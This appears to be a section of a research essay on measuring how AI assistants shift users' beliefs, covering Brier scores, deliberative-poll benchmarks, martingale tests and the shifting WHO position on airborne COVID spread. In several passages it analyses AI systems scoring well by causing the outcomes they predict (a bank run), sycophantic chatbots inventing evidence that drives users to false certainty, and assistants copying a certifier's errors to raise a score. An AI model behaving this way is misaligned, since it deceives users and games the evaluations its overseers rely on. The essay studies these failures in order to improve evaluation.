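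The truth label in this example is correct, since the bank did fail, but the AI system caused the failure that made its forecast accurate. The Brier gain even includes extra credit for surprise. The depositors' belief that the bank was safe was nearly right before the conversation, and the run made it badly wrong, so the system gets credit for correcting a mistake that it created. It would have scored higher, at +0.90, if it had made the depositors certain that the bank would fail.

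A useful warning can score badly because people act on it. Suppose an assistant correctly warns drivers of a traffic jam and raises their credence in it from 0.20 to 0.80. Enough of them take another road that the jam never forms. Their Brier gain is −0.60, although it would have been +0.60 if they had ignored the warning.

Perdomo and colleagues' 2020 theory of performative prediction distinguishes stable predictions from optimal ones. A stable prediction is the best one for the outcomes it leads to, so the forecaster has no reason to revise it afterwards. An optimal prediction has the smallest error of any prediction once each one's own effects are included. There could be two stable predictions about the bank. If depositors believe it is safe, they leave their money in and it survives, but if they are sure it will fail, they withdraw and it fails. Either belief turns out to be accurate,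 so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the one that keeps the bank open.

One remedy is to score only outcomes that users can't affect, such as tomorrow's rain, or last month's inflation rate if the statistics office has collected the data but not yet published it. This prevents an AI from scoring well by leading users to make its forecast come true, but it excludes elections, share prices, epidemics and bank runs, where AI influence may matter most.

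A small trial gives some of the same protection. A few hundred participants are unlikely to cause a run on a large bank, so the trial would show the loss of 0.36. After release, millions of people might get the same advice and cause a run, which would produce a gain of 0.74. A developer who saw the score improve might mistake the model's greater influence for greater accuracy.

Comparing users with people the AI system hasn't influenced can help only if the two groups have separate outcomes. Suppose half the depositors at one bank use the system. When the bank fails, the nonusers' credence is still 0.05, so their gain is zero and the system gets full credit for the users' gain of 0.74. The comparison has to be between banks. If 30% of banks fail when their depositors use the system and 1% of similar banks fail when they don't, the difference shows that the system is causing failures. The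 researcher could then use the 1% rate as the label, and the users' shift from 0.05 to 0.60 would score (0.05 − 0.01)² − (0.60 − 0.01)² = −0.35.

Nobody could ethically run that experiment with real banks, though a developer that released a model in some regions before others could make a similar comparison for less dangerous outcomes. The experiment would also fail if effects spread from one group to the other. A panic at the first bank may lead depositors at the second to withdraw their money, even if they have never used the AI system.

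## What can be scored when no answer can be certified?

People also ask AI systems questions that no later event will settle. Some are about policy or values, such as whether the government should pay for poorer students' university tuition. Others have a true answer, but there is too little evidence to establish it. A researcher can leave such questions out, score only their factual parts, compare the AI's influence with that of a trusted procedure, or test whether people's changes of belief are coherent.

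### Leaving questions out

Researchers can leave out a question to avoid giving it a dubious truth label, but the score then applies only to the questions that remain. They should therefore also report coverage, the share of users' questions that had a label.

Suppose 60% of users' questions have labels, and the average signed shift on them is +0.05. On the other 40%, users moved by an average of 0.10, but nobody knows the correct answers. If all that movement was toward the truth, the average over all questions is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = +0.07. If it was all away from the truth, the average is −0.01. The score of +0.05 on the labeled questions therefore doesn't show whether the AI system helped overall. On questions purely about values, there is no truth to move toward, and the researcher can report only how far people moved.

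Results on settled questions may not carry over to contested ones. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) found that six language models tended to reinforce whatever view they started with. When the models reasoned step by step, this tendency was stronger on opinions from the debate forum ChangeMyView than on forecasts, for every model and every set of instructions. The study measured the models' own reasoning, not their effect on users, but it gives reason to doubt that a good score on forecasts predicts good influence on disputed opinions.

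The rules for excluding questions, like the rules for selecting claims, need to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, a developer could call a question disputed because its system did badly on it.

Questions can also be excluded because the evidence about them is out of date. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared AI systems' influence on policy views with the results of earlier public deliberations. It left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant information had changed since the last deliberation. The remaining topics suited the method, but some were of less public concern.

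### Splitting a policy question

A policy question often contains factual questions that do have answers. One proposal in *DeliberationBench* is that the government should give every adult $1,000 a month. The table splits this proposal into statements and shows an imaginary user's credences before and after she discusses the proposal with an assistant.

| Statement | Truth label | Credence | Brier gain |
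|---|---|---|---|
| The grants would cost over $3 trillion a year, before any savings elsewhere | True (over 260 million adults × $12,000) | 0.50 to 0.90 | +0.24 |
| Only people below an income limit would qualify | False (the proposal covers all adults) | 0.40 to 0.10 | +0.15 |
| A couple would get twice as much as a single person | True (each adult gets a grant) | 0.50 to 0.50 | 0 |
| Many people would stop working | None yet (depends on evidence from a scheme of this size) | 0.40 to 0.70 | Not scored |
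| Everyone is entitled to a basic income | None (a question of values) | Not a probability | Not scored |

Her average Brier gain on the three labelled statements is +0.13. Suppose her support for the proposal also falls from 7 out of 10 to 4. The score doesn't show whether that fall was reasonable. Another user might learn the same facts and become more supportive because he cares more about poverty than about taxes.

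The result also depends on which facts the researcher includes. This assistant taught the user about the cost but not about what a couple would receive. If the researcher had tested only the first two statements, the average gain would have been about +0.20, and the researcher would have missed the omission. A fair set needs facts that each side considers important, so the researcher should ask supporters and opponents to suggest statements before the experiment.

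Splitting can also expose the factual assumptions in a proposal. Another proposal is that the US should encourage "new generation nuclear plants that minimize waste and safety risks". Someone may support it only because the wording implies that the plants would be safe. A researcher can ask separately how much waste a particular design produces, and then check whether the assistant made her belief about that more accurate.

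The unscored statements may still matter most. The user's belief that many people would stop working rose by 0.30, which could explain most of her change of mind. This belief can't be scored because small, temporary trials offer relevant evidence but can't establish what a permanent national scheme would do. The researcher should report the 0.30 rise next to the score, so that readers know how much of the influence the score leaves out.

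### Deliberation as a standard

Hewitt and colleagues solve this problem by asking whether an AI system changes people's policy views in the way that good public discussion does. Their standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts, and answer the survey again.

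The result is an estimate of what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider the issue. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that this is a hypothetical public will, not the actual one, and that participants choose among a fixed set of options.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that this process respects people's autonomy and that people can accept it as fair even when they disagree about which way views should move. Participants also hear facts and arguments they might otherwise miss, and earlier studies found that they learn from the experience. This benchmark at least specifies the process that sets the standard, whereas the 2025 US order on federal AI purchases requires truth-seeking without naming anyone to judge it.

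The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls from 2019 to 2023, which had 2,460 participants in total. The proposals covered taxes, benefits, climate and energy, voting, and the behaviour of AI chatbots, with over half about chatbots. The researchers then recruited 4,088 people in the US and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1.

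About three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, while a control group chatted with it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. The discussions lasted 10 minutes on average, and individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the US policy questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions.

For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the AI conversations with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in deliberation tended to do better in the AI conversations too, on both the policy questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). The researchers found no association in the control group (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), so they attribute the association to discussing the topic and not merely to using a chatbot.

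The control group's result is weaker evidence than it looks. That group was about a third the size of the other, so its averages were noisier and a real association would have been harder to detect. Directly testing whether the two associations differed would be more convincing than testing each one separately.

Measuring only the association also misses some large differences. Suppose deliberation changed support for three proposals by −1, 0 and +1 points, and an AI system changed it by +1, +2 and +3. The correlation would be perfect, even though the AI system raised support for a proposal that deliberation made less popular. It would also be perfect if every change from the AI system had been ten times the change from deliberation. Evaluators therefore need to report the average size and direction of the changes separately.

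### Did the AI conversations work like deliberation?

Average views moved in similar directions in the polls and the AI conversations, but the spread of views moved in opposite directions. In the polls, the standard deviation of people's ratings fell by 0.13 points. After the AI conversations, it rose by 0.11 on the policy questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. The rise was unlikely to be due to chance, but its difference from the change in the control group could have been (p = 0.07).

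Similarly, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but didn't detectably change in the AI conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71). One possible explanation, which Hewitt and colleagues suggest but haven't tested, is that the models agreed with their users more than people with opposing views would have.

Averages can hide such a difference. For example, two people might rate a proposal 4 and 6. After deliberation they both rate it 6, while after talking with an agreeable chatbot they rate it 3 and 9. The average rises from 5 to 6 either way, but the chatbot has pushed the two people further apart. People can converge on a mistake, so a narrower spread doesn't prove that their beliefs are better, but the difference in spread suggests that the two kinds of conversation affected people differently.

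The six models had much the same influence. They differed significantly on only one topic, emissions targets, and that difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The models may be alike, but only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences. Participants still rated DeepSeek as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and gave GPT-5 lower marks on most qualities, which is further evidence that users' ratings are a poor guide to influence.

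### What the polls can't certify

A deliberative poll depends on the experts who choose what goes into its briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can make that choice neutrally. They also note that the method comes from Western liberal democratic traditions and that all their data come from the US. Their polls will go out of date, especially those about AI, so the benchmark needs new ones regularly.

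The standard can also be wrong about a particular proposal. If an AI system gave users an important fact that the briefing materials left out, it might move them in the opposite direction from the poll and score worse for it. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one by one, with particular concern for any that benefit the company that made the model. A panel's forecast can be wrong too, but people can eventually check it against the outcome, whereas no outcome will show that a poll's participants reached the wrong view on whether to give every adult $1,000 a month.

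In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt have to assume that the polls would have shown roughly the same changes of mind in a different random sample of citizens. Training a model to match the polls could also reward it for moving people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. For these reasons, they warn developers not to train models this way. They say a perfect correlation isn't the goal, but a correlation of zero or below is a cause for concern.

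They recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether people come to believe true information. This combination would suit a split question, because a researcher could score the user's factual beliefs about the grants and compare her change in support with the poll. If her support moved in the same direction as the deliberating citizens' but her factual beliefs became less accurate, the agreement with the poll would be little reassurance that the AI had influenced her well.

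Running a new experiment for every model is expensive, so Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to simulate users and repeat the human experiment only when the simulation gives an unusual result. They intend to check the simulation against experimental data, but they would need to repeat that check as models change, because simulated users that matched people's reactions to one model might not match their reactions to the next.

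### Testing beliefs without an answer key

Another approach does without both truth labels and trusted procedures, and checks only whether changes of belief fit together. It relies on the martingale property, which says that a rational person's expected credence after new evidence equals her credence now:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_1 \mid p_0]=p_0$$

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give the example of a person watching two fair coin tosses, whose credence that both will be heads starts at 0.25. If the first coin lands heads, her credence rises to 0.50, and if it lands tails, it falls to 0. The two outcomes are equally likely, so her average credence after the first toss is still 0.25. Her credence is certain to change, but she can't expect it to rise on average, because if she did, she should have raised it already.

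He and colleagues turned this into a score for language models. They recorded the model's belief before and after a step of reasoning, and fitted a straight line to many such pairs:

$$p_1-p_0=\beta_0+M\,p_0+\text{error}$$

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. It should be zero if the starting belief doesn't predict the change. A positive slope means high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

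The tests covered models such as GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4. Another model read the text and rated how strongly it expressed each belief. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive.

| Type of question | Average Martingale Score, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.037 |
| Whether a conference would accept a research paper | 0.086 |
| Opinions from ChangeMyView | 0.103 |

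A score of 0.103 means that, in a single step, a belief of 0.80 rises by about 0.06 relative to a belief of 0.20. The effect can build up over many steps. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, none of the 18 scores differed detectably from zero.

On forecasts, where the researchers could check the answers, Martingale Scores further from zero went with less accurate predictions, which supports using the score as a warning sign. But they say they did not establish the same link for research papers, and they had no answers to test it against on ChangeMyView. The score therefore has the least support on questions without checkable answers, where it is most needed. A rating of how strongly a text favours a moral opinion may also not be a probability of anything, so the martingale property may not apply to it.

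Other work applies the property to models' predictions. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) had models continue sequences of random data. With yes-or-no data, the models mostly satisfied the property over short continuations but departed from it over longer ones. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the property to a model's successive answers to the same question. If the property holds, the model's probabilities converge to a limit, which researchers can use to measure the model's uncertainty.

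All these studies examine the beliefs that models express. To judge an AI system's influence, a researcher would fit the same line to users' credences before and after a conversation. Even without a truth label for the question, a positive slope could suggest that the assistant tends to confirm what users already believe.

This requires a control group, because random errors in people's answers also produce a slope. Someone who gives an unusually high answer the first time will probably give a lower one the second time. Suppose people's true credences have a standard deviation of 0.20 and each answer includes an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then the slope is −0.20 even if nobody has changed their mind. An agreeable assistant that added 0.20 to the slope could therefore score near zero. Subtracting the control group's slope would reveal the assistant's effect.

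The Martingale Score also can't detect a uniform shift in beliefs. If an assistant raises every credence by 0.10, the slope is zero, although the average change shows the shift. Augenblick and Rabin's own test, which compares how much people's beliefs move with how much surer they become, can't detect an error when everyone starts at 0.50, even if every credence then rises to 0.75. Researchers should therefore use several tests.

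### Why coherent beliefs can be false

Coherence concerns only how beliefs relate to one another. *The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk, 2023) distinguishes it from a stronger property, agreement with reality. A person's beliefs are coherent if nobody can devise a set of bets that she would accept and be certain to lose. They agree with reality only if an opponent who risks very little can't win a lot from her as events unfold. *Logic of subjective probability* (2023) also notes that coherence alone doesn't connect forecasts with reality, so testing forecasts requires outcomes.

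A chatbot can mislead people and still pass the martingale test. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a chatbot that produces evidence as if the user's guess were true. Suppose a user has a credence of 0.70 in a false statement. In line with that credence, she guesses "true" 70% of the time and "false" 30% of the time. The chatbot's evidence supports her guess with probability 0.6 and otherwise opposes it. She thinks the evidence comes from the world and updates by Bayes' rule.

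Evidence for the statement has probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 and raises her credence to about 0.78. Evidence against it has probability 0.46 and lowers her credence to about 0.61. The probability-weighted average is exactly 0.70, so the test detects no problem.

If this continues for long enough, 70% of such users become almost certain that the false statement is true, and 30% become almost certain that it is false. Their average squared distance from the truth rises from 0.49 to 0.70, a Brier gain of −0.21. This happens even though every update is coherent, because nothing in the conversation depends on whether the statement is true.

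The test would detect a more aggressive chatbot. If the chatbot always produced evidence that agreed with the user's suggestion, her average credence after one exchange would be 0.73, and other users' low credences would similarly drift down. She wouldn't notice anything wrong. As *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics* (2024) explains, a person reasoning from a mistaken model expects her own beliefs to satisfy the martingale property, even when an outsider can predict how they will drift.

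Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated 100-round conversations between chatbots and users who reasoned perfectly from what they knew. The users' beliefs started at 0.50. When the chatbot always told users what they wanted to hear, inventing evidence if necessary, about half became at least 99% sure of a falsehood. Limiting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. Some users went wrong even when they also knew that the chatbot might be flattering them. The results show that good reasoning isn't a complete defence, but they don't measure how often real people are misled.

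Conversely, a good assistant can make people's updates fail the test. Suppose people are overconfident, so that statements they rate at 0.90 are true only 70% of the time and statements they rate at 0.10 are true 30% of the time. An assistant that moves them to 0.70 and 0.30 improves their expected Brier score by 0.04. But their starting beliefs now predict the changes perfectly, with a slope of −0.5. The updates fail the test because the assistant corrected the overconfidence people brought to the conversation.

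Real updates can show a similar pattern. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 people judge whether the person in a photograph was over 21, then see an AI system's verdict and judge again. Across 60,252 pairs of answers, people who were nearly certain barely moved when the AI agreed with them and moved a lot when it disagreed, so extreme beliefs moved toward the middle on average. Kovach and colleagues point out that when people don't know how reliable a source is, Bayes' rule gives no single correct update without further assumptions. The ages in this experiment were known, so a Brier gain could show whether the large moves made people more accurate. On a question with no certified answer, a researcher who saw the same pattern couldn't tell whether the AI had corrected people's overconfidence or people had deferred to it.

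## What does the score reward when the accepted answer is wrong?

When a truth label is wrong, an AI system earns credit for moving people toward a mistake. How much these errors distort the score depends on how many there are and whether the AI system makes the same ones.

### Random errors

Some wrong labels have nothing to do with the AI system, such as a typing mistake in an answer key. Let *S* be the system's average signed shift toward the truth, and let *e* be the label error rate. On correctly labelled statements, the researcher measures *S*. On wrongly labelled ones, the same movement counts in the opposite direction, so she measures −*S*. Her overall result is

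$$\text{measured shift} = (1-e)S+e(-S) = (1-2e)S$$

If one label in ten is wrong, every score shrinks to 80% of its true size. An assistant with a true signed shift of +0.10 scores +0.08, and one with +0.05 scores +0.04, so the better assistant still ranks higher. A researcher who knows the error rate can recover the true scores by dividing by 0.8. But she will need at least 56% more statements to be equally sure that a score isn't due to chance, because the errors shrink the average without making the results less variable.

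Random errors affect the Brier gain differently. If *G* is the true Brier gain, the measured one is on average

$$(1-2e)G+2e\left[p_1(1-p_1)-p_0(1-p_0)\right]$$

The second term is negative whenever people become more certain. On a set of true statements, an assistant that moves users from 0.50 to 1.00 has a true Brier gain of 0.25, and one that moves them to 0.90 has a true gain of 0.24. If one label in ten is wrong, the measured gains are 0.15 and 0.16, so the second assistant scores higher. A credence of 0.90 scores best against these labels because only 90% of them are right.

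### Shared errors

Rankings by signed shift can also reverse if the AI system follows the certifier. Suppose one label in ten is wrong and three assistants each move users' beliefs by 0.20. The first always moves them toward the label, even when the label is wrong. The second always moves them toward the truth. The third moves them toward the truth 95% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the certifier's.

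| Assistant | Agrees with the label | Is right | Measured signed shift | True signed shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the certifier | 100% | 90% | +0.20 | +0.16 |
| Follows the truth | 90% | 100% | +0.16 | +0.20 |
| Right 95% of the time | 86% | 95% | +0.14 | +0.18 |

The assistant that follows the certifier has the highest measured score and does users the least good. When systems move people equally far, their measured scores depend only on how often each system agrees with the label. A developer who trained a system to maximise this score would teach it to repeat the certifier's mistakes, including any it would otherwise have avoided.

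The correction for shared errors depends on how the system moved people on the wrongly labelled statements, which the researcher can't know until she finds out which ones they are. Dividing by 0.8 would raise the first assistant's score to +0.25, when the true figure is +0.16.

### A reversal over airborne spread

On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) published a graphic headed "COVID-19 is NOT airborne". According to WHO's *FACT CHECK* (2020), the virus spread mainly in droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, which were too heavy to hang in the air. In the press version, *Coronavirus* (2020), WHO called the opposite message on social media "INCORRECT" and asked readers to help stop misinformation. These statements would have given a researcher a very clear truth label.

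WHO gave specialists a more cautious account the next day, in *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020). It cited an analysis of 75,465 cases in China that reported no airborne transmission. That finding is strong evidence against airborne spread only if the investigators would have noticed such spread. WHO accepted that airborne spread might be possible during certain medical procedures, such as inserting a breathing tube, and called for more studies of the air in patients' rooms. It also acknowledged that the American and European disease control agencies recommended airborne precautions for anyone caring for COVID-19 patients.

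*Changing views of how COVID spreads*, a timeline of WHO's statements, shows how its position changed over the next 21 months. In July 2020 WHO said it could not rule out that aerosols, tiny particles that linger in the air, spread the virus in crowded and poorly ventilated rooms. In October 2020 it said that this can happen, and in April 2021 that aerosols can remain suspended or travel more than a metre. On 23 December 2021, in *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2021), it used the word "airborne" for spread in ordinary settings.

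Suppose that on 1 April 2020, a user has a credence of 0.50 that COVID-19 can spread by aerosols in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. An AI assistant repeats WHO's message, and her credence falls to 0.20. The score for that conversation depends on when someone calculates it.

| Scoring date | WHO's position on aerosols in such rooms | Label | Signed shift | Brier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2020 | The virus is not airborne | False | +0.30 | +0.21 |
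| 9 July 2020 | Nobody can rule it out | None | Not scored | Not scored |
| 20 October 2020 | It can occur | True | −0.30 | −0.39 |
| 23 December 2021 | It can occur, and the word is "airborne" | True | −0.30 | −0.39 |

The wording of the statement affects when the label changes. If the researcher had asked whether COVID-19 was "airborne", the label would have changed in December 2021 instead of October 2020, because WHO didn't use the word in that way until then.

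The reversal was partly a change of definition. In March 2020 WHO counted spread as airborne only if particles smaller than five thousandths of a millimetre stayed in the air for a long time and infected people more than a metre away. Its *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* (2024) counts infection by inhalation at any distance as airborne and rejects any single size cut-off. The original graphic said the disease was not airborne, but it also warned that people could breathe in the virus within a metre of a patient, which is airborne transmission under the 2024 definition.

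Still, WHO also changed its factual claims. It had said the droplets quickly fell to the ground, and later said infectious particles can stay suspended in the air. Researchers can separate changes in factual claims from changes in word use by describing the mechanism in the statement instead of using a disputed word.

### A label that Facebook withdrew

A certifier can also withdraw a label without replacing it. On 8 February 2021, after consulting health organisations including WHO, Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured" to its list of debunked claims that it would remove. It stopped removing the claim on 26 May 2021, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19". *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020) records both decisions in later additions to the original Facebook post.

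After 107 days, Facebook dropped its label on the claim that the coronavirus was man-made. Reuters' *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021) linked the timing to President Biden's order for an inquiry into the virus's origin. PolitiFact withdrew its verdict on a similar claim the same month. Neither Facebook nor PolitiFact said the claim was true, and people still dispute where the virus came from.

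Suppose that in March 2021 an assistant lowered a user's credence that the virus was manufactured from 0.40 to 0.10. Facebook then labelled the claim "false", which gives a signed shift of +0.30 and a Brier gain of +0.15. After 26 May, Facebook no longer applied that label, so the statement has no score. Reversing the sign would treat the withdrawn label as proof that the claim is true, and entering a zero would imply that the assistant had no influence. The researcher should remove the statement and recalculate the average. If the signed shifts for nine other statements average +0.05, removing this one lowers the overall average from +0.075 to +0.05.

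The score also depends on the exact wording of the claim. A virus could have escaped from a laboratory without being manufactured there, for instance if scientists had collected it from an animal. Facebook's published wording covered only the claim that the virus was manufactured, while Morris (2021), in *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made*, described the ban as covering claims that the virus was "created in a lab". A study that applied Facebook's label to every kind of laboratory origin would have scored people as wrong for believing something Facebook had not listed as false.

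### Truth, consensus and the best reading of the evidence

The two cases show why we need to distinguish three standards. The truth is how things are. The consensus of the day is what most recognised experts or institutions say. The best reading of the evidence is the credence that a careful, well-informed person would have had, given the evidence available at the time.

Suppose the evidence available in April 2020 best supported a credence of 0.60 on the aerosol question. (The figure is invented, but the disagreement among health agencies suggests that certainty either way was unjustified.) The table gives the Brier gains of three assistants whose users start at 0.50.

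| Assistant moves users to | Scored by the truth | Scored by WHO's position | Scored by the best reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, repeating WHO | −0.39 | +0.21 | −0.15 |
| 0.60, conveying the evidence | +0.09 | −0.11 | +0.01 |
| 0.95, dissenting confidently | +0.25 | −0.65 | −0.11 |

Each standard has a different winner. On this one question, the confident dissenter scores best against the truth because it went well beyond the evidence and happened to be right. That advantage would disappear over many questions, because the Brier gain penalises overconfidence. If the evidence supported 0.60 each time, the dissenter's average gain against the truth would be −0.11, the same as its score by the best reading. These two standards therefore agree in the long run. The consensus agrees with them only if experts follow the evidence.

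Nobody certifies the best reading of the evidence at the time, and people who judge it later already know the outcome. The Independent's *World Health Organisation chief admits key error it made* quotes Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's former chief scientist, as saying that WHO should have acknowledged airborne spread "much earlier, based on the available evidence". Her admission carries weight because she was criticising her own organisation, but she made it in November 2022, with the benefit of hindsight.

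Some evidence dates from the time. On the day of WHO's graphic, NPR (2020) quoted the scientist Donald Milton, who thought the American agency was right to recommend airborne precautions given the uncertainty. Barry Jones told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that a group advising the government had judged on 14 April 2020 that aerosol spread was likely, and that officials had ignored it. In *We coped, but only just* (2026), the Inquiry concluded that the initial British guidance on infection control was flawed because it failed to consider how far the virus spread by aerosols.

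May Chu, a professor of epidemiology, defended WHO in Nature's *Why the WHO Took Two Years to Say COVID is Airborne* (2022), saying that the agency tends to be conservative to avoid putting out information that later proves incorrect. That is a good reason not to announce, on thin evidence, either that a virus is airborne or that it isn't.

### The case for deferring to consensus

If the consensus can be wrong, should a score reward AI systems for following it? In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that relying on experts is often more rational than thinking for oneself. No one person can check the evidence for most of what we know, and a layperson who tries will usually do worse than one who takes the experts' word.

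Suppose the consensus is right on 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and an AI system departs from it on 100. If it picks those questions at random, it will correct about 5 errors and introduce 95, so its accuracy will fall from 95% to 86%. Even if the 100 questions included all 50 of the consensus's mistakes, it would gain 50 right answers and lose 50, leaving its accuracy at 95%. To beat a consensus this good, it has to dissent on fewer than one question in ten and be right more than half the time when it does.

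Linda Zagzebski went further in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), arguing that when someone is a real authority for us, their belief should replace our own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Jennifer Lackey replied in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) that this leaves a person no way to notice when an authority says something absurd. She prefers to treat experts as advisers whose testimony is evidence, though usually much stronger evidence than our own. Lackey's view fits a score based on credences better, because an assistant can give the consensus great weight and still leave some probability that it is wrong.

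Users also have trouble telling which dissenters to believe. Goldman, who developed the concept of veritistic value, examined this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He listed five things a novice can look at when experts disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. None of them would have settled the aerosol question for a lay person in March 2020. WHO had the official standing, while *COVID-19 and Airborne Transmission* (2023), the dissenting scientists' own account, has many authors from departments of engineering, building science and architecture. A user who looked for medical credentials might have dismissed these scientists, although engineers know a great deal about how particles move through a room.

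Counting experts can mislead, just as counting fact-checkers can when they share a source. In March 2020 WHO noted that guidelines used in Australia, Canada and the UK were consistent with its own, but those countries may have adopted WHO's view. Goldman thought that followers who would repeat whatever a leader said add no support to the leader's opinion. Lackey argued in an earlier paper, *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), that followers are rarely so passive, and that someone who relies on an authority but would object to an obvious mistake still provides some support. The American and European agencies took a different position from WHO, so agreement wasn't automatic. An assistant could have told users about the split without deciding who was right.

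### The case for dissent

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against silencing unpopular opinions. A silenced opinion may be true, in which case people lose the chance to correct an error. Even if it is false, they lose the clearer understanding that comes from having to answer it.

Kevin Zollman modeled part of this argument mathematically in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In his model, scientists use whichever of two methods looks better to them and learn from the results of the colleagues they are connected to. When everyone sees everyone's results, the community agrees sooner but is more likely to settle on the worse method, because a few unlucky results can put everyone off the better one. Zollman's historical example is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which most researchers abandoned after a large study in 1954 failed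 to find bacteria in stomach samples. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s, and it turned out to be correct.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that the effect appears mainly on hard problems, where the methods are almost equally good and scientists have little data. In other conditions, more communication does no harm. But the consensus is also most likely to be wrong on these hard problems.

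A widely used AI system makes the problem worse because everyone who relies on it can be misled at once. If 1,000 people each ask a different adviser, and each adviser independently errs 10% of the time, about 100 people get a wrong answer on any question, and the other 900 can correct them. If all 1,000 ask one AI system with the same error rate, they all get the right answer on about nine questions in ten, but on the tenth they are all misled and no one is left to notice the mistake. The average signed shift is the same in both cases, so the score doesn't distinguish between them.

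Some evidence suggests that dissent helped correct the error over aerosols. In July 2020, 239 scientists published an open letter asking WHO to reconsider, according to *WHO*, a report by the American radio station WHYY. A WHO official replied that the evidence was "not definitive", but within days WHO acknowledged for the first time that aerosol spread outside medical settings might be possible. The timing doesn't prove that the letter caused the change. Milton later joined the group that WHO consulted on its 2024 definition. If social media companies and AI assistants had treated the scientists' view as misinformation because of the March label, they would have hindered the people who turned out to be right.

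Not all dissent is useful. Biddle and Leuschner argued in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015) that some of it holds science back, for instance when researchers have to spend their time answering baseless objections or avoid a subject for fear of attack. In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), de Melo-Martín and Intemann replied that nobody has found a reliable way to identify harmful dissent, and that attempts to suppress it risk suppressing valuable dissent too. A shared AI system also has an advantage over scattered advisers, because its developer can correct a known error for everybody with a single update.

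Much of the conflict eases once we separate what people believe from what they investigate. Philip Kitcher observed in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that science can do better when some researchers work on a theory that looks less likely. Those researchers don't have to think the theory is probably true. Similarly, an assistant can tell users that the consensus is probably right, how confident the evidence allows them to be, and what the serious objections are. Following the consensus does harm mainly when the assistant presents it as certain or hides the disagreement. Scores based on "true" and "false" labels encourage the assistant to present the consensus as certain whenever it can predict the label.

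### Labels with probabilities and dates

Replacing "false" with a probability reduces that pressure. If statements that WHO rejects turn out to be true 10% of the time, the label could be 0.10 instead of 0. Under the Brier gain, an assistant then does best by moving users to 0.10 rather than to complete disbelief. The change doesn't affect rankings by signed shift, because it multiplies every shift on such a statement by 0.8.

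A probability label, such as a market price or a panel's forecast, still penalises someone who has good reason to disagree with it. A small difference between labels can also change a gain into a loss. For the user whose credence that the virus was manufactured fell from 0.40 to 0.10, a label of 0.20 gives a score of +0.03 and a label of 0.30 gives −0.03. The score changes sign at 0.25, halfway between her two credences. On a disputed question, the researcher should report this threshold so that readers can compare it with their own view of the evidence.

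Researchers can correct a score later if they date its labels. For each label, the researcher records the exact statement, the date, the definition of any technical term and a saved copy of the source. When the certifier changes its position, she recalculates the score and publishes both results. Readers can then see how the system did by the standards of the time and by what people have learned since.

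She can't count on anyone to announce the change. Advisory Board's *The coronavirus is airborne* (2022) notes that WHO "quietly" updated its web page in December 2021. A study that stored only the word "false" would have kept the old verdict, and one that stored only a link to the page would have lost the evidence for it. Regularly checking every label, including the uncontroversial ones, also gives an estimate of the error rate. If 6 labels out of 200 reverse within five years, at least 3% were wrong either before or after the change, and labels that nobody has reconsidered may be wrong as well.

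Rescoring comes too late for people an AI system has already misled, or for a developer who used the old score to choose between two models.

### Testing on past mistakes

A developer could use settled cases to test in advance how an assistant handles a mistaken consensus. The assistant and its users would see only the evidence available at the time, such as what doctors knew about ulcers in 1980. The developer would then score their beliefs against what we know now.

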